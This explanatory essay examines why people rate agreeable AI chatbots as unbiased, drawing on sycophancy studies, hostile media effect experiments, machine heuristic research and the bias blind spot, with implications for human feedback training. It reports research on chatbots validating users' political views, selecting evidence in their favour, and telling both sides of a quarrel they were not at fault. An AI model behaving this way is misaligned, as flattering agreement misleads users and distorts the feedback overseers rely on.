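# Why people judge agreeable AI systems as unbiased, and what that means for human feedback

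## What it means to call an AI answer biased, and where human feedback comes in

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn part of their behaviour from people's opinions of their answers. Developers pay people to compare answers, and they also collect ratings from users. Governments and critics judge whether a model leans to one side in politics. All of this depends on people being able to tell a fair answer from a slanted one, which they may be bad at when they hold a view on the matter themselves. People tend to see an AI system as neutral when it agrees with them and as biased when it disagrees.

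Suppose Maria wants stricter gun laws in the United States and David wants looser ones. Each asks the same chatbot whether stricter laws would save lives, and each lets their opinion show in the question. The chatbot gives Maria the case for stricter laws and David the case against them, and both say afterwards that it was fair.

Maria and David are invented, but their situation is close to a real experiment. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. In the set-up that Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* describes, participants first stated how far they supported gun control and how certain they were. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a chatbot instructed to validate their beliefs, one instructed to challenge them, or one with no special instructions.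 People viewed the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased.

### Stance, slant, perceived bias and accuracy

In a case like this, people can use the word "biased" to mean several different things. An answer's *stance* is the position it takes. Maria's answer, for example, favours stricter laws. Its *measured slant* is how one-sided it is by a test that does not depend on the tester's own opinion, such as whether it leaves out the other side's main arguments. Its *perceived bias* is how biased it seems to the person judging it, usually recorded as a number on a rating scale. Its *accuracy* is whether its statements are true.

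Maria's answer has a clear stance, a high measured slant and, to Maria, a low perceived bias. It may also be entirely accurate, because a writer can slant an account by choosing what to include. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) notes that framing and selective evidence can slant answers from OpenAI's own models "even when individual facts are correct". If David reads Maria's answer and calls it propaganda, the disagreement has to come from the readers, because the text is the same. The *perception gap* is the part of the difference between perceived bias and measured slant that comes from the judge's own stance.

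Measured slant can depend on whether one measures a single answer or a whole system. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that sends a model pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing political sides, then compares the depth, engagement and evidence in the two responses. A chatbot that argued equally well for Maria and for David could do well on that comparison, although each of them got a one-sided answer. It would do worse on Anthropic's separate count of how often responses acknowledge opposing views, and under OpenAI's scoring, which penalises an answer for amplifying the user's political stance or for covering only one side when the user did not ask for that.

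Some people would even call the chatbot's treatment of Maria and David a kind of neutrality. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) list eight ways to approximate neutrality. One of them, "reflective neutrality", matches each user with a system that shares the user's bias. They rate it as useful and clear to the user but failing on safety and fairness.

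### When an accurate answer favours one side

A fair answer is not always in the middle. RAND, an American policy research organisation, spent a decade reviewing studies of gun laws. RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) reports supportive evidence that child-access-prevention laws, which hold adults responsible for keeping guns away from children, reduce firearm homicides and self-injuries among young people. It reports similar evidence that stand-your-ground laws and permissive concealed-carry laws increase firearm violence. RAND published the fifth edition of the review in January 2026 (RAND, 2026), and child-access laws still get its highest evidence rating, according to the military news site We Are The Mighty.

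A chatbot that reported these findings correctly would please Maria more than David. David would be right that the answer favours one side of the argument, but that alone would not show that something had gone wrong in producing it. *Billionaire-funded 5th Edition of RAND's Gun Policy Report* (Williams, 2026), published on a gun-rights group's website, calls the new edition just as "anti-gun" as the first four and points to the donors who pay for it. A funder's politics is a reason to check the evidence, but it does not show which way the evidence points.

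According to *Bias*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Thomas Kelly's book *Bias: A Philosophical Study*, Kelly defines bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm, often the norm of treating like cases alike. The reviewer insists that the cases must be alike in relevant ways. A judge who convicts when the evidence is overwhelming and acquits when it isn't treats defendants differently, but shouldn't be called biased for it. By the same reasoning, an AI answer doesn't violate a norm when it reports stronger evidence for one side because that side has stronger evidence.

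The reviewer also offers a counterexample to Kelly. A basketball referee who repeatedly makes the same wrong call, equally often against both teams, departs systematically from the rules, yet "incompetent" seems a better word than "biased". By this reasoning, a chatbot that regularly gets dates wrong is inaccurate, but it is biased only if its answers favor a side.

This works for questions that evidence can settle, such as whether a storage law prevents deaths. Whether the deaths prevented justify the burden on gun owners is at least partly a question of value, and such questions may have no agreed neutral point to measure from. Fisher and colleagues argue that the moderate view between left and right is itself a political position, and that taking no position favours whichever side is already stronger. Even a fact can look like an endorsement. In their example, a user asks what share of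 the budget should go to schools and a model replies with the current share, which some readers would take as approval of that figure. Giving every view equal room can also make a weak position look as credible as a strong one.

Different kinds of neutrality also conflict. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts John Rawls's argument that neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect cannot all hold at once, and that neutrality of effect is unachievable. A school, for example, may teach without meaning to favour any way of life and still make some more common. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* finds no widely accepted definition of neutrality across disciplines, and Anthropic acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition.

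Without a zero point, no one can say how biased an answer to such a question actually is, and this limits what anyone can claim about a perception gap. But one can still give Maria and David the same answer and see whether their ratings differ, without needing a theory of neutrality.

### What counts as sycophancy

The chatbot in the example showed what AI researchers call *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user beyond what the facts or merits warrant. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, define it similarly, as excessive agreement, flattery or validation. Studies are less consistent in how they measure it. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, note that some studies test whether a model accepts a false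 claim, while others test whether it backs the user in a personal quarrel, supports the user's politics or goes along with the user's framing of a problem.

In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted sycophantic behaviours by whether the model responds to the user's position or to the user as a person, and by whether it does so explicitly or through subtler means such as framing, omission and tone. The table gives the number of papers they found for each type; a paper can count more than once.

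| What the model responds to | Explicit form | Papers | Implicit form | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A claim one can check | Contradicts a correct answer to match the user's error | 44 | Carries on without correcting the user's error | 11 |
| An opinion, value or interpretation | Adopts or endorses the user's view | 30 | Selects evidence or omits alternatives in the user's favour | 16 |
| The user's abilities or character | Praises or flatters the user | 12 | Defers to the user or lowers standards | 1 |
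| The user's feelings | Endorses an emotional reaction, warranted or not | 11 | Puts comfort first and avoids upsetting feedback | 5 |

They then asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Of the researchers, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, but they agreed much less about what it is. Dropping a correct answer when the user pushes back had the highest average rating, 2.13. Presenting information selectively to support the user's opinion averaged 1.75 and unwarranted praise 1.74, but leaving out feedback that might hurt the user's feelings averaged only 0.39. The ordering based on the whole group's average ratings was very reliable (0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but the reliability of any single expert's ratings was 0.18, so one researcher's ratings are a poor guide to another's.

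The confusion has practical effects. Ye and colleagues point out that Google's Gemini family ranks as the most sycophantic in SycEval, which challenges a model's factual answers, but the least sycophantic in ELEPHANT, which covers advice and personal conflicts.

Of these behaviours, the two that matter most for perceived bias are agreeing with the user's opinions, whether openly or through the selection of evidence, and validating the user's conduct. A user can look up the capital of France, but has no similar way to check whether a chatbot has been fair about gun control or about who was to blame for a row with a sister. The user's own view can therefore have more influence on whether the answer seems fair.

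Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, tested for validation of conduct using posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They kept posts where readers had largely sided with the writer, and had a model retell each story from the other party's point of view, which gave 1,591 pairs. They then asked 11 language models for a verdict on both versions. On average, the models told both parties that they were not at fault in 48% of cases. Unusual moral views could explain why a model sides with one party, but a model that sides with both is following the user. Users have a hard time noticing this because each party sees only one conversation, as do Maria and David unless they compare their conversations. As Cheng and colleagues say, a single query gives little basis for judging whether a model affirms too much.

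### Where people's judgements enter

The *raters* whose opinions shape AI systems include paid workers and ordinary users. Paid workers contribute mainly by comparing answers. A worker reads a prompt and two candidate answers and marks the better one. Developers collect many such choices, called *preference data*, and use them to train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answers raters will like. They then let the chatbot produce answers, score these with the reward model, and adjust the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This process is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

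An annotator's choice between two answers does not record the reason for it. The reward model learns to favour similar answers whether the annotator picked one because it was true or because it agreed with them and therefore felt fair. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 88.7% of the experts agreed that RLHF or similar preference learning is the primary cause of sycophancy. This is informed opinion, not a measurement, and 47 of the 106 experts had written papers in the review. Batista and Griffiths (2026) suggest more tentatively, in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, that training a system to be helpful may lead it to favour material that validates the user's story over material that gets the user closer to the truth. Human comparisons are also not the only training signal. Anthropic rewards Claude for responses that fit written character traits, one of which is to answer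 so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal.

Ordinary users give feedback when they press a thumbs-up button or answer a satisfaction question. Developers can use these ratings to train a model or to decide which version to release. Naveed and Fain (2026) warn in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* against relying on such approval alone, since a user may reward agreement rather than usefulness. In their study, an assistant instructed to put accuracy first was far better at keeping its correct answers under pressure than the same model without those instructions, but users found it less respectful and less satisfying.

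Annotators and users could push a model in different directions. An annotator often reads a prompt that somebody else wrote. If annotators mistake agreement with *themselves* for fairness, and most of them share a political outlook, the model may drift toward that outlook for everyone. A user who presses thumbs-up is rating an answer to the user's own question. If users make the same mistake, the model learns to agree with whoever is asking, which is how Maria and David came to get opposite answers. (Annotators who write their own prompts are in the user's position here.)

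The remaining route for human feedback is through public and official verdicts on whether a model is biased. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) sets out "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" as the two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. The Department of Energy (2026) has since added both to its own purchasing guidance. Agencies must also ask vendors for a channel, such as an email inbox, through which users can report outputs that break the principles, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. An official who used such a model to summarise the research on gun storage might get an accurate answer, find it partisan and report it. Someone would then have to decide whether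 the answer was biased or only seemed so because of the official's own views.

A difference between readers' verdicts would not by itself show which reader is wrong. Kelly suspects that people with accurate views on a topic also tend to be better judges of who is biased about it, so it may be reasonable for a person's views to influence the verdict somewhat. But people who train, rate or regulate AI systems usually treat a report of bias as information about the system, so they need to know how much it reflects the person who made it. They can't learn this from Maria's and David's conversations, because the two read different answers. This could be tested by giving both of them the same answer, or by giving Maria two equally one-sided answers that favor opposite sides, and checking whether a person's stance changes what they report as bias.

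## How news audiences judge bias: the hostile media effect

Long before chatbots, researchers gave people on opposite sides of a dispute, like Maria and David, the same news reports to judge. Each side tended to see balanced coverage as biased against it. This is called the *hostile media effect*. Balanced coverage agrees with neither side, so this finding doesn't directly explain why people call an agreeable chatbot fair. Later experiments are more relevant because they used news that did take a side.

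### The coverage of the Beirut massacre

*The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985) describes two studies that led to the best-known experiment on the effect. Three days before the 1980 American presidential election, the researchers telephoned 160 registered voters. Two-thirds thought the media had been fair, but 89% of those who saw favouritism said it worked against their own candidate. Voters choose their own newspapers, so these people may have been describing different coverage. After the election, the researchers therefore asked supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan to rate the same articles, and found no general tendency to see bias against their own side. Few of these participants had strong feelings about either man, and the election was over.

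They needed an issue that people cared about more. In September 1982, after Israeli troops moved into West Beirut, Lebanese Christian militiamen killed civilians in the refugee camps of Sabra and Shatila, and people argued over how much Israel was to blame. The researchers recruited 144 Stanford students, some of them through pro-Arab and pro-Israeli student associations. On average, the pro-Israeli students assigned Israel 22% of the responsibility, and the pro-Arab students assigned it 57%. The students, mostly in small mixed groups, watched six national television news segments totaling 36 minutes, then filled in a questionnaire.

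| Judgement of the programmes | Pro-Israeli (68 students) | Neutral or mixed (49) | Pro-Arab (27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = strongly biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = strongly biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Share of references to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| Share of references to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Share of neutral viewers who would become more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |
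| Editors' personal views (1 = anti-Israel, 9 = pro-Israel) | 3.8 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

Both camps thought the programmes favoured the other side, and they can't both be right about the direction of the bias. Their estimates of favourable and unfavourable references are more surprising than their verdicts on fairness, because a question about what the programmes contained should leave less room for opinion.

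Vallone and colleagues had no independent measure of the coverage's slant. They could establish that a viewer's stance changed the perceived bias, but not how far either camp's rating was from the actual slant. Neutral students rated the programmes as leaning somewhat against Israel, but the researchers advise against using those ratings as the standard. American opinion generally favoured Israel, so students who called themselves neutral may have shared that lean without noticing, and the neutral students who knew most about the conflict gave ratings midway between the two camps. A panel of moderates asked to decide whether an AI model is biased could also share a lean without noticing.

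Within each camp, the students who rated their own knowledge highest tended to see the most bias against their side. The correlation was 0.31 among pro-Israeli students and 0.41 among pro-Arab students, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Emotional involvement was more weakly related to perceived bias, but the students who felt well informed were mostly also the emotionally involved ones, so the two are hard to separate. A 16-question quiz showed the same pattern, usually less clearly, but the researchers made little use of it because people disputed the facts it asked about. Kelly may still be right that people with accurate views tend to be better judges of bias, but in this study the students who considered themselves well informed were further apart in their judgments than the rest.

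### Why the two camps saw different programmes

Researchers have proposed three explanations for the hostile media effect. Suppose a chatbot tells Maria, who supports a gun law, and David, who opposes it, that some studies of the law found a benefit and others found none. Under *selective recall*, each mainly remembers the part that hurts their own side, so Maria remembers the studies that found no benefit and David remembers those that found one. Under *selective categorisation*, they remember the same sentence but assign it to opposite sides. Maria takes it as a concession to gun owners, and David takes it as an argument for regulation. Under *different standards*, they agree that the sentence is even-handed but object to the balance, because each thinks the other side's studies don't deserve a mention. Naive realism, the conviction that one sees the world as it is, gives people an obvious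 reason to object in this way.

Vallone and colleagues concluded that viewers differed both in what they saw and in the standards they applied. Their evidence for the first difference is the viewers' counts of references. Viewers made these after the programme, though, so the counts don't show whether someone forgot the favourable references or never regarded them as favourable. To look for a difference in standards, the researchers adjusted statistically for how favourable each student thought the content was, and a large gap in perceived bias remained.

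Schmitt, Gunther and Liebhart (2004) tested all three explanations with 87 supporters and 63 opponents of genetically modified food. The two sides categorised the same content differently and applied different standards, but only the difference in categorisation appeared to explain why they saw hostile bias. According to *The Oxford Handbook of Political Communication*, two later studies also supported selective categorisation, whereas earlier ones had pointed to different standards.

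Why Maria and David disagree matters to anyone who collects opinions of AI answers. If they disagree only about standards, a developer could write down what a fair answer has to include and ask them to rate answers against that. But if they assign the same sentence to opposite sides, asking them to count the points for each side wouldn't help, because their counts would differ too, as the Stanford students' did.

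The content of a headline still affects how readers judge it. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) had a language model rewrite opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal American news channel. In the first experiment, which recruited 179 Republicans, the model only replaced emotive words with milder ones, and readers trusted the headlines no more than before. In the second, the model changed how the headlines framed the issue. Conservatives then found them more trustworthy and more complete, and liberals did not rate them worse. Trust is not the same as perceived bias, but the result is hard to explain if readers simply reject whatever comes from the other side.

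Feroz and Kunst also asked six language models to answer as if they were the human participants. In the first experiment, the simulated conservatives responded strongly to the milder wording, but it had no effect on the real ones, so a developer who used simulated readers to find out what seems fair would have got the wrong answer.

### How large the effect is

In 2011 Hansen and Kim combined 34 studies and found an average correlation of 0.296, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.223 to 0.367. Krismer (2020), in *The Hostile Media Effect*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, reports this figure and criticises how they got it. Hansen and Kim mixed experiments in which everyone saw the same report with surveys about news coverage in general, where people may have had different reports in mind. They also did not separate studies of balanced news from studies of slanted news.

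Krismer included only experiments in which two opposing groups rated the same report on a scale from biased against one side to biased in its favour. Across the 23 studies, the groups' ratings differed by an average of 0.67 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.93). If ratings follow a bell curve, this means that the average person in one group rates a report as more favourable to the other side than about three-quarters of the other group do. The two meta-analyses agree more closely than the criticism might suggest, since a correlation of 0.296 is equivalent to a difference of about 0.62 standard deviations.

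Results vary widely around this average. Krismer's figure for the Beirut experiment at Stanford is 2.24, the largest in the collection. Later studies have tended to find smaller effects, so someone who knows only that experiment will overestimate the usual effect.

It is less clear how much people have to care about an issue for the effect to appear. Hansen and Kim found a stronger effect among more involved people, but Krismer, who classified involvement differently, found no reliable difference. The failed election studies still suggest that some involvement is necessary. If so, a paid annotator with no interest in gun laws may judge an answer about them fairly well, while the user who asked the question is more likely to have a view.

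### When the report does take a side

The classic effect, in which both sides see balanced content as hostile, does not quite cover the answers that Maria and David got, because those answers were not balanced. The *relative hostile media effect* is a closer precedent. Gunther and colleagues introduced the term in 2001, in a study of news about research on primates. In the relative effect, the side that slanted content favours sees less bias in it than the other side does, and may even find it entirely fair. This can happen even when both sides agree about which way the content leans.

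In 2011, Feldman's *Partisan Differences in Opinionated News Perceptions* tested this in three online experiments with opinionated cable news, where the host argues openly for a position. Audiences as a whole saw more bias in opinionated programmes than in ordinary ones. But people who agreed with the content saw less bias in it than people without a strong view, and much less than people on the other side. These differences were clearest when they judged the host. Feldman calls this a "bias against bias", because people object to slant mainly when it goes against them. The pattern was not uniform. Krismer's meta-analysis includes one comparison from Feldman's work in which the difference is close to zero (0.02).

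In *Algorithmic or Human Source?*, Jia and Liu (2021) used a neural network to turn real headlines about Donald Trump into hostile, neutral and favourable versions. One hostile version was "Donald Trump Lied About His State of The Union Ratings". They asked 511 Americans to rate 15 headlines from −5 (strongly biased against Trump) to +5 (strongly biased in his favour). Among participants who saw a human reporter's name under the headlines, Trump's opponents rated the hostile headlines −1.98 on average, and his supporters rated them −2.91. Opponents rated the neutral headlines 0.38 on average and supporters rated them −0.10, so each side saw a slight lean towards the other, as in the classic hostile media effect.

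In this experiment, headlines slanted towards one side looked fairer to that side than to its opponents, but no fairer than neutral headlines. Trump's opponents placed headlines that attacked him about two points from the middle of the scale, and neutral headlines less than half a point from it. Participants in the experiments of Rathje, Ye and colleagues seem to have gone further, since they viewed validating chatbots as unbiased. This may be because slant is easier to recognise in a headline that contains the word "lied" than in a chatbot that leaves out the other side's evidence.

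The comparison also has a weakness. Jia and Liu decided which headlines counted as neutral by asking 90 other people to rate them beforehand. The neutral point is therefore an average of opinions, and a different group might have put it somewhere else.

People who see ordinary news as hostile also tend to get their news elsewhere. *The Oxford Handbook of Political Communication* cites a 2007 study by Morris, which found that people who thought the mainstream media were against them were more likely than others to rely on Fox News for most of their news. This may be partly because viewers learn from a partisan channel that its competitors are biased. Either way, a news organisation that reports evenly can lose part of its audience to one that doesn't, and the people who leave may believe they are moving to something fairer.

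### The same text from a newspaper and from a student

Gunther and Schmitt (2004) showed that the effect also depends on where people think a text comes from. They gave a text about genetically modified food to biotechnology researchers who supported such food, members of a food cooperative who opposed it, and neutral readers. Some participants believed the text was a story from a national newspaper, and others believed it was a college student's essay. According to UW-Madison College of Agricultural and Life Sciences' *Hostile media or fair and balanced reporting?*, supporters and opponents both thought the newspaper story was slanted against them, while neutral readers found it fair. When participants believed it was a student's essay, this perceived slant disappeared, and on some measures partisans thought the essay favoured their own view. Krismer calculated two effect sizes from this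 experiment, 0.81 and 0.12, presumably for the newspaper and the essay.

Psychologists already knew the opposite pattern as *biased assimilation*. In 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, which gave mixed results on whether it deters crime. Each side accepted the study that supported its view and criticized the other, and the two sides ended up further apart.

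Gunther attributes the difference to reach. People compare an essay only with their own opinion, but when they read a newspaper they also worry about its influence on other readers. Krismer's meta-analysis offers suggestive evidence for this. The effect was smaller for texts with a small apparent audience, but the difference was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests. Newspapers and student essays also differ in ways other than reach. Jia and Liu point out that Gunther and Liebhart, who ran a similar experiment in 2006, admitted that partisans may simply have trusted a student more than a journalist.

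A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, like the essay, but everybody knows that millions of other people use the same chatbot, so it is also like the newspaper. If reach is what matters, Maria might see a mixed answer as support for her view when she reads it alone, and see the same answer as hostile when she thinks about what the chatbot tells the public. She could then give the answer a thumbs-up and also complain about it to a government agency. This is a guess based on the newspaper experiments, which did not involve chatbots.

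Ron Seely, a journalist the college interviewed about the study, felt he had done his job if both sides complained. The Beirut results are a reason to distrust this rule. Both sides complained about those programmes, but the neutral students, who may not be reliable judges, thought the programmes leaned against Israel. An AI developer who gets complaints from both left and right can't conclude from them that the model is neutral.

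Readers also consider a source's loyalties when judging bias. The *Handbook* describes an experiment by Ariyanto, Hornsey and Gallois (2007), in which Indonesian students thought the same article was biased against Christians when it appeared in a Muslim newspaper and against Muslims when it appeared in a Christian one.

### News with a machine's byline

Readers might suspect a machine of bias less than they would a person, because it has no religion and does not vote. In 2008 the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar used the name *machine heuristic* for the mental shortcut of assuming that whatever a machine selects is objective and free of ideological bias. Waddell (2025), in *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization*, traces the idea to an experiment that Sundar and Nass published in 2001. Their participants thought news stories were higher in quality,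 but no more credible, when a computer had supposedly selected them. Other researchers later applied the idea to stories that a machine had supposedly written.

Two sets of experiments support the idea that people see less bias in news attributed to a machine. In 2019 Waddell presented political stories as coming from Fox News or MSNBC and varied the named author. Readers saw less bias in stories attributed to a machine, which made the stories more credible to them. The journalism site NewsLab reports that a joint human and machine byline did best. In a study by Cloudy, Banks and Bowman (2023) using news about abortion, participants thought a machine was a less biased source than a human, and those who thought so saw less hostility in the story. In both cases the byline affected credibility or perceived hostility indirectly, by changing how biased people thought the story or its source was.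 The researchers attributed those judgments to the machine heuristic.

People do not always trust a news source more when they think it is less biased. *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* reports that people trusted human journalists more than AI ones but thought the AI ones were less biased. The study also looked at readers' ideological distance from the news outlet. In a study of 420 people in Singapore, Tandoc, Lim and Wu (*Man vs. Machine?*) found no overall difference in credibility between human, machine and joint authors.

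Waddell's newer experiment gives stronger evidence against the machine heuristic, because it measured the assumption directly. In July 2023, 820 Americans read a story about the weather or the stock market. Some versions gave only figures, and others added a disputed interpretation, such as that President Biden's policies were responsible for the rise in share prices. The byline was either "Blake Campbell, reporter" or "Automated Insights, algorithm reporter", and it did not affect the text. Perceived bias averaged 3.11 on a seven-point scale for the algorithm and 3.22 for the human, a difference that could easily be chance. When Waddell asked whether a story by an algorithm must be objective and free of bias, people tended to disagree (the average was 2.89 out of 7). They also found the human's story more authentic and more trustworthy.

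Waddell told half of the participants beforehand who had written the story, and nearly all of them remembered. Among the others, no more than 53% could name the right kind of author afterwards. Some earlier experiments that found no effect from a machine byline never checked whether readers had noticed it, and many may not have. But even the participants in Waddell's experiment who knew that an algorithm had written the story saw no less bias in it. The University of Florida's *People Trust Human Journalists Over Algorithms*, about an earlier study of Waddell's, suggests that assuming machines are unbiased might even backfire, because readers who expect a machine to be free of error and bias are easily disappointed.

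For chatbots, the more important question is whether a machine byline brings opposing readers' ratings closer together. Jia and Liu also varied the byline in their experiment with the Trump headlines, so we can compare bylines directly. The table gives the difference between the average ratings of Trump's supporters and opponents, in points on the scale from −5 to +5.

| Headlines | Human reporter | Algorithm | Both |
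|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile to Trump | 0.93 | 1.07 | 1.12 |
| Neutral | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Favourable to Trump | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.62 |

Jia and Liu expected the largest differences under the human byline, since earlier work suggested that people react more strongly to sources they consider credible. Instead, the human byline has the smallest difference in every row. For the slanted headlines, the variation between bylines could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that algorithms make partisans more suspicious, but there is also no sign that an algorithm's byline made them agree.

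In *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025) showed 2,011 Americans five pairs of invented social media posts with news headlines, and asked which headline in each pair was more trustworthy and which one they would rather read. The posts were attributed to Fox News, MSNBC, CBS News or an invented outlet called "AI News", which supposedly worked without any human involvement. Participants strongly preferred their own side's outlets and rated AI news as poorly as the other side's, whatever they thought of AI in general. The researchers had expected AI news to rank between the two. In all these experiments, AI was named only as the source of a finished text, so unlike Maria's and David's chatbot, it could not find out what its readers believed and agree with them.

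## Why people see bias in others and not in themselves

When Maria calls an article about gun laws propaganda, she is probably sincere. Both she and David, who calls the same article balanced, think they have read it fairly. Two ideas from psychology, naive realism and the *bias blind spot*, help explain why neither notices the effect of their own stance. The bias blind spot is the tendency to see bias in other people more readily than in oneself.

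### Naive realism, claim by claim

Lee Ross, one of the researchers behind the Beirut experiment, set out naive realism with Andrew Ward in 1996. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004), in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, restate the account. It attributes three assumptions to people, who mostly make them without putting them into words:

1. I see things as they are. This applies to political questions as well as to tables and chairs.
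2. Other reasonable people who have the same information will see things the same way.
3. If someone doesn't, the reason must lie in that person, who is uninformed, irrational or biased.

Suppose Maria believes that stricter gun laws save lives, and thinks she believes it because the evidence shows it. When David disagrees, she may first assume that he hasn't seen the evidence, so she shows it to him. If he still disagrees, she can no longer explain this by his being uninformed, and if he seems intelligent in other ways, the remaining explanation for her is that he is biased. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Peace in the Middle East May Be Impossible*, Ross says that people expect their opponents to agree once they have heard how things really are, and take continued disagreement as a sign of bias. David can reason the same way about Maria. Neither sees a reason to check their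 own view, because each started by assuming that it reflects the facts.

Naive realism also affects what people expect from a neutral observer. If Maria thinks she sees things as they are, she will expect an impartial person to side with her. In a 1999 study by Kruger and Gilovich, which Pronin, Gilovich and Ross summarise, people divided responsibility for something they had produced with a partner. They expected the partner to be self-serving, and a neutral third party to agree with them more than with the partner. A chatbot that agrees with Maria therefore behaves as she would expect a neutral observer to.

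### Asking people about their own biases

*The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002) begins with three surveys. In one, 24 Stanford students read short descriptions of eight biases, including the hostile media effect, and rated how strongly they and the average American showed each one. The descriptions used the words "tendency" or "effect" instead of "bias". On a scale from 1 to 9, the students gave themselves 5.31 on average and the average American 6.75, and they rated themselves lower on all eight biases.

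Because Stanford students may have good reason to think they reason better than the average American, Pronin and colleagues asked 30 students a year later to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank (5.05 against 5.85) and was statistically reliable for only four of the eight biases, which did not include the hostile media effect. The students also rated themselves on three failings that people notice in themselves, namely procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a task will take. They rated themselves slightly worse than their classmates on these, though that difference could be due to chance. If the students had only wanted to look good, they would presumably have rated themselves better than their classmates on these failings too.

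In the third survey, the researchers questioned 76 travellers at San Francisco airport. The travellers thought they were less prone than other travellers to biases that are hard to notice in oneself, but about equally prone to those that are easy to notice. Most of the hard-to-notice biases are also the more embarrassing ones, so the survey can't show whether people fail to see these biases or don't want to admit them. Pronin and colleagues think embarrassing biases tend to be hard to notice because people try to get rid of the embarrassing failings they notice, so those that remain are mostly ones they haven't noticed.

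In their next study, they told people about a bias just after those people had probably shown it. They asked 91 students to rate themselves against other Stanford students on six traits, such as dependability, objectivity and selfishness. Overall, 79 rated themselves better than average. On the next page, the students read that 70–80% of people do this, and then said how they thought the most accurate and objective measures would rate them. Only 24% of the 79 said they had been too generous. Another 63% stood by their ratings, and 13% thought they had been too modest.

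Some of them were surely right, since about half of any group is better than average. But the researchers calculated that at most 46 of the 79 students could have been right, and 60 refused to back down, so at least 14 were wrong, although nobody can tell which ones.

The last study tested whether people would recognise a bias in someone else after both had shown it. Twenty pairs of students took a made-up test of "social intelligence". The researchers told one student in each pair, chosen at random, that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 pairs, the student with the better score thought the test was more valid than their partner did. All the students then read about people's tendency to favour tests they do well on, saw both partners' scores and opinions, and rated how much each person's score had influenced that person's opinion of the test. In those 15 pairs,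 students rated the influence on their partners at 4.30 out of 7 on average and the influence on themselves at 3.57.

Most of this difference came from the students who had done well. They gave their unsuccessful partners 5.00 and themselves 3.67, whereas the unsuccessful students rated themselves and their partners about the same. The difference was also smaller, and no longer reliable, when students were asked about a "self-protective" tendency instead of the influence of the score. The study was small and its result is fairly fragile. It also doesn't show whether people see more bias in anyone else or only in those who disagree with them, because the students never judged a partner with the same score.

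### Looking inward for bias

People can read a description of a bias and still not recognise it in what they have just done. One explanation is the *introspection illusion*, in which people look for bias in their conscious reasons, find none and conclude that they were fair.

Suppose Maria wonders whether she called a chatbot's answer fair only because it agreed with her. She remembers thinking that it cited good studies and had a calm tone. She did have these thoughts, but she can't observe what made the studies seem good to her. When David, a gun owner, calls a pro-gun answer fair, she can't observe his thoughts, so she judges him by his behaviour and by what she knows about people in general. He looks biased to her. If he says he has examined his thinking and found no bias, she is unlikely to be convinced.

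Pronin and Kugler tested this in *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (2007). They asked participants to judge how prone they or other students were to various biases, then asked how they had reached their answer. Participants said they had relied more on looking inward when judging themselves, and more on how people generally behave when judging others. People also seem to think they should judge this way. In a related study that Pronin, Gilovich and Ross describe, Harvard students said that looking inward would be more useful for them, but that the average Harvard student would do better to consult general theories of behaviour.

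People can even become more confident that a judgement was unbiased when they have just made it. Ehrlinger, Gilovich and Ross asked some people to rate themselves on a series of traits, and others only to imagine doing so. Those who made the ratings thought the wish to look good influenced their answers less than those who only imagined it did, even when the researchers counted only people whose ratings were above average. A user who is asked whether a chatbot was fair just after talking to it is in a similar position.

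*Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) tried to replicate Pronin and Kugler's result, with mixed success. Its 404 American and Canadian participants said they relied more on how people generally behave than on looking inward, even when they judged themselves, though the preference was weaker than when they judged others. Differences in how much people looked inward accounted for only about 1% of the variation in their blind spots. Both studies relied on people's own reports of how they had made their judgements, which may be inaccurate because they are themselves a product of introspection.

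If the explanation is right, telling people about a particular bias may not help, because they will look for it in their thoughts and not find it. Consistent with this, participants in Frantz's *I AM Being Fair* learned that liking someone can distort one's view of a conflict, but failed to correct for this when asked. Teaching people that introspection is unreliable may work better. According to study notes in Knowt's *The Introspection Illusion*, students showed no blind spot after Pronin and Kugler gave them an article about unconscious influences on behaviour.

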